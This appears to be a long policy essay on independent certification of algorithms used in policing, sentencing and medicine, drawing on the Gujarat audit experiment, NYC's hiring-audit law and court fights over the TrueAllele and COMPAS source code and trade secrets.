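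An injunction is also an inefficient way to deal with faulty software. The watchdog would have to discover the fault, show that a police force was breaking the rules and persuade a judge, and the order would bind only that force, not the vendor. Other forces could keep using the product until the watchdog acted against them too, whereas a certifier could reach every buyer by withdrawing one certificate. Injunctions are better suited to problems such as a force scanning people at a protest without good reason.

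Webster welcomed the plan a fortnight later. But in the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked who would determine "the efficacy and acceptability of individual technological applications", how national standards would emerge, and whether the new body would have enough money and specialist staff. He had seen police forces run live face recognition in different ways, so the standards would have to cover the operators as well as the software.

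A certifier could also check ministers' claims. The Home Office described the replacement search software as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". The laboratory's results were good but did not fully support that claim, because gaps between groups reappeared at higher thresholds. In the same announcement, the Home Office credited fixed cameras in Croydon with 173 arrests and quoted the Metropolitan Police's figure of a 10.5% fall in crime on the previous year. Crime can fall for many reasons, so a certifier would want figures from similar areas without the cameras before confirming that they had reduced it.

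Without waiting for the bill, the government has spent £11 million on tripling the number of police vans with live face recognition in England and Wales.

### Two precedents in Britain

The new body is likely to absorb the work of two officials who have each overseen a scheme in which outsiders check practice against a code. Each scheme shows part of how a certifier could work, though neither certifies algorithms.

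The Forensic Science Regulator's statutory code has applied in England and Wales since October 2023. For many of the forensic activities it covers, the code requires the laboratory to hold accreditation from UKAS, the national accreditation body. UKAS assessors visit the laboratory, watch staff at work and read the records of how it validated its methods. If the laboratory uses software to interpret DNA mixtures, it must show that the software works when its own staff use it on the kinds of sample they handle. An expert who gives evidence must declare whether the work complied with the code.

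This approach catches errors that a product certificate would miss, since a good program can give bad results in a laboratory that contaminates its samples. It could also cover the police units that run face searches, where the choice of threshold and staff training matter as much as the algorithm. But each laboratory tests the software for itself, so laboratories repeat each other's work and no central examiner holds the vendor to a demanding standard.

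The sanctions for breaching the code are mild. A court may take a breach into account, but the breach does not automatically exclude the evidence. The Home Office notes that the regulator can investigate a police force and issue a compliance notice if the force's work poses a substantial risk to the criminal justice system. The regulator had neither power before Parliament passed the Forensic Science Regulator Act in 2021. When many police digital forensics units missed a 2017 deadline for accreditation, it had no legal means of making them comply. That experience counts against relying on a voluntary label for police technology.

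The new body may not extend this system to face recognition. The Home Office said in the consultation that it did not necessarily intend to regulate all biometrics the way it regulates forensic evidence. This is partly reasonable because police often use a face match only as a lead, not as evidence in court. But an arrest based on a bad lead harms the person arrested even if the match is never used in court.

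The surveillance camera scheme was looser. An earlier commissioner invited councils, police forces and other organisations to have an outside certification body check their cameras against a government code of practice. The code covers, for example, whether the cameras have a stated purpose, whether the public can find out who runs them, and who may see the recordings. Joining was voluntary, and the certificate went to the operator of the system, much like the Joint Commission's certificate for hospitals. It showed that a town managed its cameras responsibly, but not that any face recognition software attached to them worked. A separate scheme let manufacturers declare that their own cameras met basic cybersecurity requirements.

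### Tests and proposals in the United States

NIST comes closest to doing a certifier's technical work. Developers send it their face recognition software as a compiled program, so they don't have to reveal the source code. NIST runs the program on large collections of images and publishes the error rates. It keeps the images secret, so vendors can't tune their products to them, which partly addresses Lord Sharpe's worry about gaming.

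NIST sets no pass mark and does not approve products. Developers take part voluntarily, and the version they submit may differ from the one they sell to police. Someone else has to decide whether an error rate is low enough for a particular use, and they may be keen to reassure the public. In the 2022 debate, Lord Sharpe answered a question about racial bias by saying that NIST had found "almost indetectable bias" in the algorithm used by the Metropolitan and South Wales forces. Earlier in the speech, he had mentioned that all forces also search photographs after the event, but he gave no test results for that software. A certificate that named the product, the version and the use would have made the limits of his answer easier to see.

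The proposed Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act would strengthen NIST's role by directing it to write testing standards and run a testing programme for software that analyses evidence, such as DNA-mixture programs. Federal agencies could use only software that had been through the programme. The bill would also stop vendors from using trade secrecy to keep the software from defendants. Representative Mark Takano first introduced it in 2019 and has reintroduced it since, but Congress has not passed it. Even if it did, the testing duty would fall on federal agencies, while state and local laboratories handle most criminal cases.

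For the risk scores that judges use, the most detailed criteria come from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and campaign groups. In 2019 it published ten minimum requirements. Several are things a certifier could check directly:

- The training data must measure what the tool is supposed to predict, so arrests can't simply stand in for crimes.
- A tool must not merge separate predictions, such as missing a court date and committing a violent crime.
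- It must indicate how uncertain each prediction is.
- Outside researchers must be able to examine its design and training data.

A certifier would have to do a lot of interpretation to apply the second requirement. The Public Safety Assessment that Dane County tested gives separate scores for missed court dates and new crimes, which seems to comply. But a second formula then combines them into one recommendation to the commissioner. The certifier would have to decide whether to examine only the scores or also the combined recommendation.

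The requirements remain recommendations, and a court can adopt a score without checking it against them.

In April 2025, a memorandum from the White House budget office required federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. The category covers many law enforcement uses, including identifying suspects. Agencies had until April 2026 to bring existing systems into line or stop using them. But each agency is responsible for its own testing, and its chief AI officer can waive requirements. The memorandum also does not cover city police, state courts or the companies that supply them, so it does not apply to most of the tools in this field. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed an oversight committee that would include outsiders.

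### Why the field has no gatekeeper

A company selling AI that reads medical scans must satisfy the FDA before it can sell to any American hospital, but a maker of police software can sell first to whichever police force is easiest to persuade, then use that sale to reassure the next one. Few American police agencies buy enough to make a national vendor pay for an independent test, though a large buyer can insist on one, as Britain's Home Office does when it funds face recognition.

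Police technology in Britain may soon have fewer buyers. In the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told MPs in September that she still wanted to replace the present 43 forces with fewer regional ones and a national police service. If the national service bought technology for every force, it could refuse any product without an independent test report. That would be quicker to arrange than a statutory certifier, but it would leave the decision to the police, who would be judging products they wanted to use.

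Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check police algorithms themselves. Researchers can't test a product if they don't know that police have it, and defendants can't challenge a search that nobody has disclosed. The Lords committee asked for a compulsory register of police algorithms because, without one, outsiders could hardly find out which tools were in use and where. The government preferred to leave transparency to individual police forces, arguing that fixed rules might turn it into a box-ticking exercise.

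Courts are therefore the main check, and they act late. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, walked past a South Wales Police face recognition camera in Cardiff in December 2017. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had used the technology unlawfully, partly because it had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The judges did not find that the software was biased, only that the force didn't know whether it was. The maker had declined to share details of its training data, citing commercial confidentiality.

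If technology were tested in court, as Kit Malthouse prefers, this would become the normal procedure. It would depend on challengers like Bridges, who knew about the cameras and had lawyers willing to take the case. Most people affected by a tool are in a weaker position. A defendant who pleads guilty may never learn that a face search led police to them. Even a court that hears a challenge has no laboratory to measure how often the tool is wrong.

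## Keeping the certifier independent and competent

If makers choose and pay their certifier, a strict certifier may struggle to stay in business. A company whose scan-reading AI fails can take its next product to a more lenient certifier, and certifiers know this. They also have a reason to skimp on testing, because a maker who only wants the certificate won't pay extra for a careful examination.

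*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) collects evidence from other trades of what can compromise an auditor's independence. Drivers who can choose where to have their car's emissions tested tend to abandon stations that fail them. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, auditors were more lenient with companies they had inspected before. Selling advice creates a further conflict of interest. The accountancy firm Arthur Andersen earned consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, which overstated profits by $1.5 billion.

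### An experiment with factory audits

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories must submit a yearly audit by a private firm that they hire themselves. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but doing one properly at a typical textile plant would have cost the auditor about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. This happened despite apparently strict rules. Audit teams needed science or engineering degrees and had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years running, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who cheated.

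In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report a two-year trial on 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- They sent engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, unannounced.
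- In the second year, they paid the more accurate half of auditors 52,500 rupees and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many reported readings were just below it. The changes cut false reports by 80%, to about 6% of audits. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so hiring more honest firms does not fully explain the improvement.

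Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, almost entirely at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. Better information probably changed behaviour only where plants expected the regulator to act on it. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% where the excess was less than half the limit.

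Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four changes, although reported readings jumped when the accuracy bonus began. They warn that the spot-checkers might have started colluding with auditors if the scheme had lasted longer.

### What carries over to AI

The incentives are the same when companies choose among licensed private regulators, as Hadfield and Clark propose, so the Gujarat result casts some doubt on their proposal. The state could also revoke the Gujarat auditors' licences, but the auditors did not report honestly until somebody repeated their measurements. Hadfield and Clark could reply that the government in their proposal would check outcomes directly, but it could not do so for people a court has detained.

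Spot checks should be easier for software in one respect, because a second laboratory can run the same version of a scan reader on another set of images, whereas a factory's pollution changes from day to day. But Gujarat's auditors took far more readings than a certifier handles products. If each report has a 20% chance of being checked, an auditor who falsifies ten has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one of them checked, while a certifier that wrongly passes two products has only a 36% chance. An AI scheme would therefore need to repeat most of its tests.

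Random assignment is harder to copy. Any competent engineering college can measure sulphur dioxide, but few laboratories can judge DNA-mixture software, and those that can may have worked with its maker. A scheme could choose certifiers at random from a short list of specialists for each kind of product. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, an approach that would suit complicated software.

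The scheme would also need some compulsion, because a vendor that drew a strict examiner could leave a voluntary scheme. Even in Gujarat, which could close a plant that filed no audit, about 30% of the plants in the study filed none in a given year.

### The PIP breast implants

Certification can also fail because the certifier examines the wrong things. According to Bristows' *Case Analysis* (2017), the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of medical-grade silicone, a fraud that came to light in 2010. Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, sued TÜV Rheinland, the notified body that had assessed PIP's quality system.

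TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. It never inspected the company's business records or had the implants tested. Schmitt argued that checking the records, making surprise visits and testing the implants could have exposed the fraud.

The European Court of Justice (2017) ruled that the device law of the time did not generally require notified bodies to do any of these things. They had to investigate further only if they had evidence that a device might break the rules. Palmer and Campbell explain in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that the court recognised that the notified body's work was meant to protect patients, but left national courts to decide whether patients could sue it. Those courts had already disagreed. National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that a court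 in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, whether or not PIP had deceived it, while German courts had rejected such claims.

*EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017) reports that the case heavily influenced the revision of EU device law. Notified bodies must now visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years. That may catch a factory using the wrong silicone, but a software company can replace its product many times in five years.

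A software vendor could commit a similar fraud by submitting one version for certification and selling a cheaper one. A certifier that only read the vendor's file would miss the switch. The certifier could instead test the copy running in a hospital or police station without warning the vendor, much as the Snell Foundation buys certified helmets from shops to test them.

### New York City's compulsory bias audits

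New York City's Local Law 144 shows what can happen when audits are mandatory but enforcement is weak. Since July 2023, the law has barred employers in the city from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for racial and gender bias within the past year. The employer chooses the auditor, who must have no financial stake in the company or the outcome. The employer must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tool.

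For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students looked for evidence that 391 employers were complying with the law and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Nobody could say how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because the law covers a tool only if its score is the only factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrules the rest. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each described its hiring process.

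The law sets no pass mark, but nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, a rule-of-thumb threshold in American discrimination cases. The ratio compares how often a tool selects people from different groups, so it is 0.8 if the tool selects 40% of women and 50% of men. The tools may have selected people that evenly, but an employer with a bad result also had good reason to keep it private. The city could fine an employer at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while published evidence of discrimination might lead to a much more expensive lawsuit.

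*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer can therefore look for an auditor whose methods suit it.

In December 2025 New York State's Comptroller published an audit of the city agency that enforces Local Law 144, New York City's law on AI in hiring. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors judged enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the agency's handling of complaints. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that they found 17 possible breaches among 32 companies, while the agency had found only one in the same group. The agency struggled most when an employer disclosed nothing, which is when applicants most need its help.

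The agency has agreed to most of the recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes the agency as having more money, more staff and a more aggressive commissioner, but it is describing the agency's work in general. A medical or policing scheme could avoid the worst of these problems by keeping a public register of every covered tool and making it illegal to buy an unlisted one.

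### Choosing and paying the certifier

Raji and colleagues conclude that a regulator or accreditation body should choose the auditor, or that a central fund should pay for the audit. Makers could still cover the cost through a levy, as long as no maker's payment depended on its audit result.

In criminal justice, public funding does not remove the conflict of interest, because the state is also the customer. Britain's Home Office wants police to use face recognition far more widely, so a certifier that depended on its funding would have reason to please it. Many of the people Friedman and colleagues consulted preferred a public certifier, but such a body would need a budget that the ministry responsible for the police could not cut.

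A certifier should not sell advice to the companies it examines. It can explain why a product failed, but if it also charges to fix the product, it ends up judging its own work. While experts are scarce, this ban may leave a small developer without help, because the only people able to help may be the ones who will later examine it. Compulsory rotation has weaker support. A new auditor may notice problems the old one missed but lacks what the old one had learned, and Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports.

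#### Refusals and appeals

If refusals are secret, a maker can keep applying to different certifiers until one passes its product. Suppose each certifier has a 10% chance of wrongly passing a certain faulty product, independently of the others. A maker that can try five certifiers has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of getting the product certified. A shared register of applications and refusals would stop this.

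Some makers might avoid a voluntary scheme that published every failure. American audit regulation offers a compromise. The oversight board keeps certain criticisms of an audit firm private if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. The same rule would be reasonable for a product not yet on sale, but a hospital already using a sepsis alert that has failed needs to know at once.

When the certifier refuses a product, the maker should be able to appeal to people who took no part in the decision. Patients, defendants and independent researchers should be able to challenge an approval. If only makers can appeal, the certifier will hear about products it wrongly refused but not about those it wrongly approved, and it will become more lenient as a result.

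#### Liability for a bad certificate

PIP collapsed after the fraud, which made its certifier a more attractive target for lawsuits. Liability gives a certifier a financial reason to be careful, but one that had to pay for every injury might refuse anything unusual or charge fees that only large companies could afford. Liability only for negligence is better, provided the law defines what a careful examination includes. Otherwise a certifier can defend itself as TÜV Rheinland did, by showing that it wasn't required to look.

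Lawsuits over risk scores are unlikely to succeed in criminal justice, so losing the right to certify is a more practical penalty there. The FDA can already withdraw accreditation from a food auditor that certifies a supplier later linked to an outbreak.

#### Seats for affected communities

Technical experts can overlook a question that affected people would ask early. Raji and colleagues note that NIST did not measure demographic differences in its regular face recognition tests until 2019, after outside researchers had exposed such differences in commercial software. The rest of a large board can easily outvote a single patient or former defendant, so these members should have some power of their own, such as the right to add a test or publish a dissent.

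Public complaints are an imperfect substitute. Residents of poorer and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report problems with their streets, and they may also be less likely to report faulty software.

### Certifying people, processes or firms

Even an honest certifier may lack the skill to test AI. In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government considered three ways to raise the quality of firms that examine AI, but excluded the certification of AI products from the roadmap's scope.

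| What to certify | What it would show | The government's view |
|---|---|---|
| People | An examiner has the right skills and knowledge | Most promising in the near term, but a regulated profession may be premature |
| Processes | A firm carries out a particular test, such as a bias audit, to a standard | Premature, because best practice is still changing |
| Firms | A firm is competent, impartial and consistent | Premature, because there are too few standards to assess firms against |

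The roadmap found that existing certificates for AI examiners were of uncertain quality and that none came from an accredited body. Firms struggled to recruit people who understood machine learning, law and governance, and mostly trained their own staff because outside courses were expensive or impractical. Depending on the service, examiners also need access to training data, a model's internal parameters or records of updates. The government promised a consortium to start building the profession. *AI assurance leading the AI profession responsibly*, from BCS, the British computing institute, says the consortium will write a code of ethics and recommend routes to registration.

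Starting with people makes sense when the main problem is a lack of skills, but it doesn't change who pays them. Gujarat's auditors had the required degrees and certificates but still filed false reports.

Accreditation could be more useful if it tested firms' work as well as their paperwork. In one study that Raji and colleagues cite, food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, and a randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent. An accreditor could plant faults in a product, send it to two AI certifiers, and compare their reports.

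### An audit oversight board

After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to supervise the firms that audit listed companies. Raji and colleagues propose a similar board for AI auditors, either inside a public agency or as a separate public-interest body. It would set the scope and standards of audits, decide whether auditors must rotate, restrict their consulting work, and discipline those who break the rules. It could also vet auditors before they gain access to confidential systems.

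The proposal would combine the board with a register of audit results and a national system for reporting harm from algorithms, which would help auditors decide where to look. It would also open accreditation to public-interest groups, law firms and journalists, since academics may favour questions that make interesting papers.

Some evidence suggests that inspecting auditors works. Firms that the accounting board could inspect produced better audits than firms it could not, which were mostly abroad. But Congress let companies keep paying their own auditors, so the conflict of interest remains and the board can only police it. An AI board that also assigned auditors and ran the central fund would be closer to what worked in Gujarat. One board could supervise the examiners of both medical and police software, because the rules on money and conduct would be much the same. It could leave the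 tests to specialists in each field.

### Signs of a captured certifier

A very high pass rate is a reason to look more closely. It may be innocent, since makers often fix their products before applying, so it is useful to compare the rate with the results of an independent test. Under Gujarat's old system, auditors reported 83% of readings as within the limit. A later survey of plants under that system found only 57% within the limit, although it included plants that had filed no report.

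Results that cluster just within the passing threshold are more suspicious, because honest measurements of varied products should be spread out. The audit reports in Gujarat showed this pattern, so a regulator could have spotted it without visiting the factories.

Unpublished criteria are another warning sign, because outsiders cannot tell whether the certifier applied the same test to everyone. An applicant's control over the examination is also a warning sign. Raji and colleagues describe an audit of the hiring-software company Pymetrics in which the company helped frame the questions. They also describe an audit of its competitor HireVue in which the auditor reviewed documents for only one of the company's assessments. HireVue required people to sign a confidentiality agreement before they could read the result.

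A certifier's financial accounts can reveal as much as its reports. If one vendor provides a third of its income, or if it earns more from advice than from examinations, it can hardly afford to reject its best customers' systems. A certifier that has never withdrawn a certificate, even after hospitals or police forces have reported serious faults, has probably stopped looking for reasons to withdraw one.

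## Legal protection for trade secrets during an audit

Even an honest, skilled certifier will miss faults if the vendor won't let it inspect how the software works. Vendors often refuse because they regard this information as a trade secret, and the law partly supports them.

A dispute over access can involve three separate interests. The vendor wants to stop rivals from copying its product. The patients or defendants whose records trained the model want those records kept private, even if the vendor is willing to disclose everything. A person the software has flagged wants to contest the result. An auditor's promise of confidentiality protects the vendor, and removing names from the data helps protect the people in it, but neither gives a defendant evidence to use in court.

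### What a trade secret is

A trade secret is business information that gives its owner an advantage over competitors and that the owner has taken care to keep secret. A patent holder publishes an invention in return for a temporary monopoly, while the owner of a trade secret publishes nothing and can't stop a rival from discovering the same thing independently. Cybergenetics, the American maker of the DNA-mixture program TrueAllele, has patented the program but keeps the source code, the instructions its programmers wrote, as a trade secret.

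A trade secret stays protected when its owner shares it with someone who has a duty to keep it confidential. Companies routinely share secrets with employees and suppliers, and an auditor can accept the same duty. Publishing an algorithm does end the protection, and no court can make it secret again. Vendors therefore have good reason to fear leaks, but not to claim that any outside inspection would destroy their secret.

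Some trade-secrecy claims are also too broad. For example, a face recognition company might call its false match rate for Black women confidential, although no competitor could build a product from that number. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) lists trade-secrecy claims among the difficulties of enforcing the EU's AI Act.

### Ways to show a secret

The most confidential arrangement is a filing that only a regulator sees. The regulator can compare many products, but everyone else has to trust its judgement.

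A private certifier can get the same material by signing a confidentiality agreement. The terms depend on which side needs the deal more, and a vendor may try to use the agreement to suppress a bad result. Certifiers should reject any agreement that lets the vendor control what they publish about safety.

Some vendors will show their code only in a room they control. The New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021) describes such an offer from Cybergenetics to a defence expert in a murder case. The expert could read the code on an isolated computer under video surveillance, but could not run it and could take notes only by hand. Any breach of the terms would have carried an automatic $1 million penalty. The offer was of little practical use, because the company's founder, Mark Perlin, estimated that reading all 170,000 lines would take about eight and a half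 years at ten lines an hour.

A court can set fairer terms in a protective order. The Superior Court of New Jersey's *Protective Order for Litigation Involving Trade Secrets*, issued in the same case, restricted access to the code mainly to outside lawyers, court staff and experts who had never worked for a competitor. They could use it only for that case. If anyone disputed a claim of secrecy, the party making the claim had to justify it. Because a judge can punish a breach as contempt of court, an automatic fine is unnecessary.

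Another option is *escrow*, in which a neutral third party holds a copy of the code and releases it under agreed conditions, such as the vendor's bankruptcy or a court order. Escrow would suit software that changes often, because the version that produced a result may no longer exist by the time of a trial. Cryptographic methods can help show that the stored copy is the one the police used.

Public release, the most open option, works well for a risk score that adds up a few points, or for an open-source program such as EuroForMix. A company that depends on selling its model would lose much more from release, and patients' records shouldn't be published at all.

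### What European examiners may demand

Under the European Commission's *Annex VII* to the AI Act, the notified body examining a system gets full access to the training, validation and test data it needs, remotely if appropriate. It can demand further tests from the provider and must run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It may examine the trained model and its *parameters*, the numbers the model learned in training, only after every other reasonable method has proved insufficient, and it must give reasons for asking.

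The European Commission's *Article 74* gives national market surveillance authorities, which check products after sale, a similar right to documents and data. They may see source code if they need it to judge whether the system complies and if tests and checks based on the provider's material have not settled this.

This order makes sense for most products, since testing a scan reader on new patients usually reveals more than reading its code and exposes less. But an examiner may need to look inside the software to discover that the tests were insufficient. The most useful kind of access depends on the software. A neural network's behaviour comes mostly from its parameters, while a DNA program's assumptions are largely in its code, and Annex VII does not mention code.

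*Article 78* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires anyone who applies the Act to keep trade secrets, including source code, confidential. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data and must delete it when they no longer need it. Early deletion could be a problem in criminal cases, because a prisoner may challenge a conviction years later. If a police force builds its own high-risk system, the technical documents stay on police premises, and only security-cleared staff of the supervising authority may read them. The confidentiality duty does not override any duty to provide information under a country's criminal law.

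*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) finds a similar pattern in the rules for general-purpose models, where sensitive information goes to a narrow audience and the public gets a summary. People affected by some listed high-risk systems, including those used in courts, can ask for an explanation of the system's role from the organisation that made the decision. That is useful for an appeal, but it gives them no right to test the model.

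The privacy of people in the data needs its own safeguards. Team-NB, the association of medical notified bodies, says in its position paper *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that its members' access to makers' data must comply with data protection law. For example, the AI Act itself, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets conditions for using sensitive data to detect bias. A company must first establish that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. It must then limit reuse, control access and use measures such as *pseudonymisation*, which replaces names with codes.

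### Confidential filings in the United States

The federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for government staff to disclose companies' secrets without legal authority. The law blog Written Description (2022) reports the usual view that agencies therefore cannot publish what companies give them in confidence. It also describes law professor Christopher Morten's argument that agencies have more power to publish it than most people assume.

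The FDA's rules also protect trade secrets and confidential commercial information in device filings from public records requests. The summaries the FDA publishes leave out the model and the full data. For roughly a quarter of AI devices, the public record neither reports a clinical study nor states that there was none, so a hospital can't tell whether the maker did no study or the FDA is keeping one confidential. Requiring every summary to state which studies were done, if any, would solve this without exposing any code.

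### The sentence of Eric Loomis

A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison, partly because of his COMPAS risk score. According to the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Trade Secrets and Algorithms as Barriers to Social Justice* (2017), Loomis could not see how the software weighted each factor, because its developer considered that a trade secret. He argued that this violated due process, his right to fair legal procedure, because he could not challenge the score's scientific validity. He also objected to the software's use of sex as a factor.

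The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Loomis in 2016. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) reports that judges may consider a COMPAS score, subject to "limitations and cautions". The score must not determine the sentence, and any report containing it must warn the judge that the developer keeps the weights secret. The vendor's account, equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, emphasises that the trial judge had other reasons for the sentence. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as Written Description (2017) notes.

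Loomis could check whether the form recorded his criminal history correctly, but he couldn't find out how much each item counted toward his score. The required warning doesn't fix this, because it cautions judges without indicating whether the score is likely to be too high or too low.

### New York's DNA software and the Pickett ruling

New York City's medical examiner developed its own DNA-mixture program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and used it in thousands of prosecutions. A state forensic commission had approved the program. The office resisted requests for the source code until a federal judge ordered it to show the code to the defence. ProPublica later got the code released to the public.

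Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer for the defence, found that the code did not match the method in the validation studies. The program sometimes dropped one of the tested DNA locations from its calculation without any notice to the user. The program multiplies the ratios from each location. Suppose all but one of them together give a ratio of 10,000 in favour of the suspect's presence, and the last gives 0.1, which is evidence against it. The correct combined ratio is 1,000, but a program that drops the last location reports 10,000. Dropping a location could also lower the result, but computer scientists who advised the court in *Pickett* said that the hidden function tended to overstate the evidence against defendants. The medical examiner's office phased the program out.

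Corey Pickett's lawyers relied on this history when they asked for TrueAllele's code. Police had arrested him after a fatal shooting in Jersey City, and TrueAllele linked his DNA to a revolver and a ski mask. Prosecutors cited 36 validation studies by Cybergenetics, police laboratories or both, none of which had examined the source code. According to the campaign group Upturn, all of the studies were also older than the version of TrueAllele used in the case.

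The New Jersey appeal court ordered disclosure of TrueAllele's code under a protective order. It held that a defendant who shows a particular need can examine the code of novel DNA software, along with its bug reports and change records, before a judge decides whether the evidence is reliable. The judge should consider whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how to protect the company and whether the case has any unusual features. Eighteen other courts had refused access to TrueAllele's code, but the New Jersey court thought many of them had relied on one another's decisions and on Perlin's own testimony.

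The ruling is less convincing on STRmix, a competing program. The judges wrote that independent analysts had discovered false results in 60 cases by reviewing its code, but elsewhere in the ruling they accepted that testing had found its errors first. STRmix (2021) said in a statement that several briefs in the case had misdescribed its software. FST is much better evidence for the value of reading code, because the review of its code revealed a function that the published studies had not mentioned.

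### Should vendors have a privilege?

A *privilege* is a right to withhold relevant evidence, such as a client's right to keep conversations with a lawyer private. New Jersey gives trade-secret owners a privilege unless it would conceal fraud or cause injustice. Wexler argues in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* that criminal courts should not recognise this privilege at all. She considers it historically unfounded, harmful to defendants and unnecessary for protecting vendors. It also gives vendors more protection than trade-secret law, which deals with people who steal or misuse a secret. A defence expert who reads code under a court's supervision does neither.

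Perlin replied in *Pickett* that at least ten other groups had developed similar software and would benefit from seeing his. He also argued that the defence did not need the code, because Cybergenetics publishes its method and lets people test the program online. In Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, he asks why anyone would spend years reading code when they could run the software on data.

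The argument about competitors is weak, because a protective order can exclude them, and courts have long used such orders in patent disputes between rivals. The argument for testing is stronger, because reading code can show that a program departs from its published method but seldom shows how often that matters. Tests can measure this, though they may miss a function that operates only in unusual mixtures. A defence expert who can both read the code and test the program has the best chance of finding a serious error.

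### Later rulings and Idaho's law

Three weeks after *Pickett*, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania (2021) followed it and ordered Cybergenetics to produce its code in a case against a man named Ellis. Most courts have not ordered disclosure. *TrueAllele® Source Code*, Cybergenetics' list of rulings on access to its code, consists mainly of refusals, the latest from a Georgia trial court in February 2026.

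The most important recent decision is *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (Bove, 2026), in which a federal appeals court held in March that prosecutors could show that the TrueAllele software was reliable without disclosing its source code. The court upheld the use of TrueAllele to link Anderson to a gun. The software had calculated that the DNA mixture was 11.5 trillion times more probable if Anderson had contributed to it than if a stranger had.

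Anderson's lawyers had received much more than Loomis's. They had access to the algorithm, a log of changes and bug fixes, and a computer running TrueAllele with about 27,000 DNA profiles for testing. Cybergenetics had also run the evidence through five other programs, and the court described their results as similar to TrueAllele's. They all linked Anderson to the evidence, but the figures Perlin published in Forensic Magazine ranged from 1,710 to 17.2 trillion. The two programs he considered most powerful gave results in the trillions. The comparison is good evidence that the match wasn't an artifact of TrueAllele, but weaker evidence for the size of the figure it reported.

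The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. *Anderson* concerned what prosecutors must show before a federal jury can hear the evidence, while *Pickett* concerned what a defendant may examine under New Jersey's unusually generous disclosure rules. The courts do disagree about which experts must accept the software. The New Jersey judges wanted to know whether computer scientists accepted it, but the federal court was satisfied with acceptance by DNA specialists. *When Disciplines Disagree* (Schwartz, 2024) finds that courts overwhelmingly side with forensic experts, even on questions about software. That is a mistake when the question is whether the code does what its designers intended, because finding that out is a computer scientist's job.

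*Anderson* also shows a drawback of protective orders. One of Anderson's experts had already read TrueAllele's code for the Ellis case but identified no specific fault in it at Anderson's hearing. The judges counted this against Anderson and noted that he had not asked for relief from the Ellis order. If every defendant needs separate permission to use what an expert already knows, the same expensive work may have to be repeated in each case.

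Legislators can settle trade secrecy questions before a case goes to trial, as Idaho did in 2019 for pretrial risk scores. Its law lets the public inspect and test the records and data used to build or validate a tool. Defendants may review the calculations behind their own scores, and vendors may not use trade secrecy to block disclosure in a criminal case. Disclosure is a small burden when a tool's points are already public, but the data behind the tool may contain other defendants' records, which need separate protection. The law would not have helped Loomis, even in Idaho, because it covers pretrial release, not sentencing.

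### What a certifier should always publish

A company can keep its model secret while the certifier publishes enough for others to judge the certificate. Kapczynski (2022) points to largely forgotten Supreme Court cases that put the public's right to know above trade secrets. In 1919, for example, the Court let Kansas require a syrup maker to print the proportions of its ingredients on the label. Publishing a sepsis model's error rate would reveal far less about how to copy the product. For every certified system, the public record should include:

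- the exact version, its intended use and the settings tested, including any alert threshold
- the error rates, overall and for each group, with the number of cases behind them
- the known faults, and the people or conditions that the tests left out
- who did the tests, who paid, and whether anyone outside the company examined the code, parameters or training data
- any later restriction, suspension or withdrawal, with the reason

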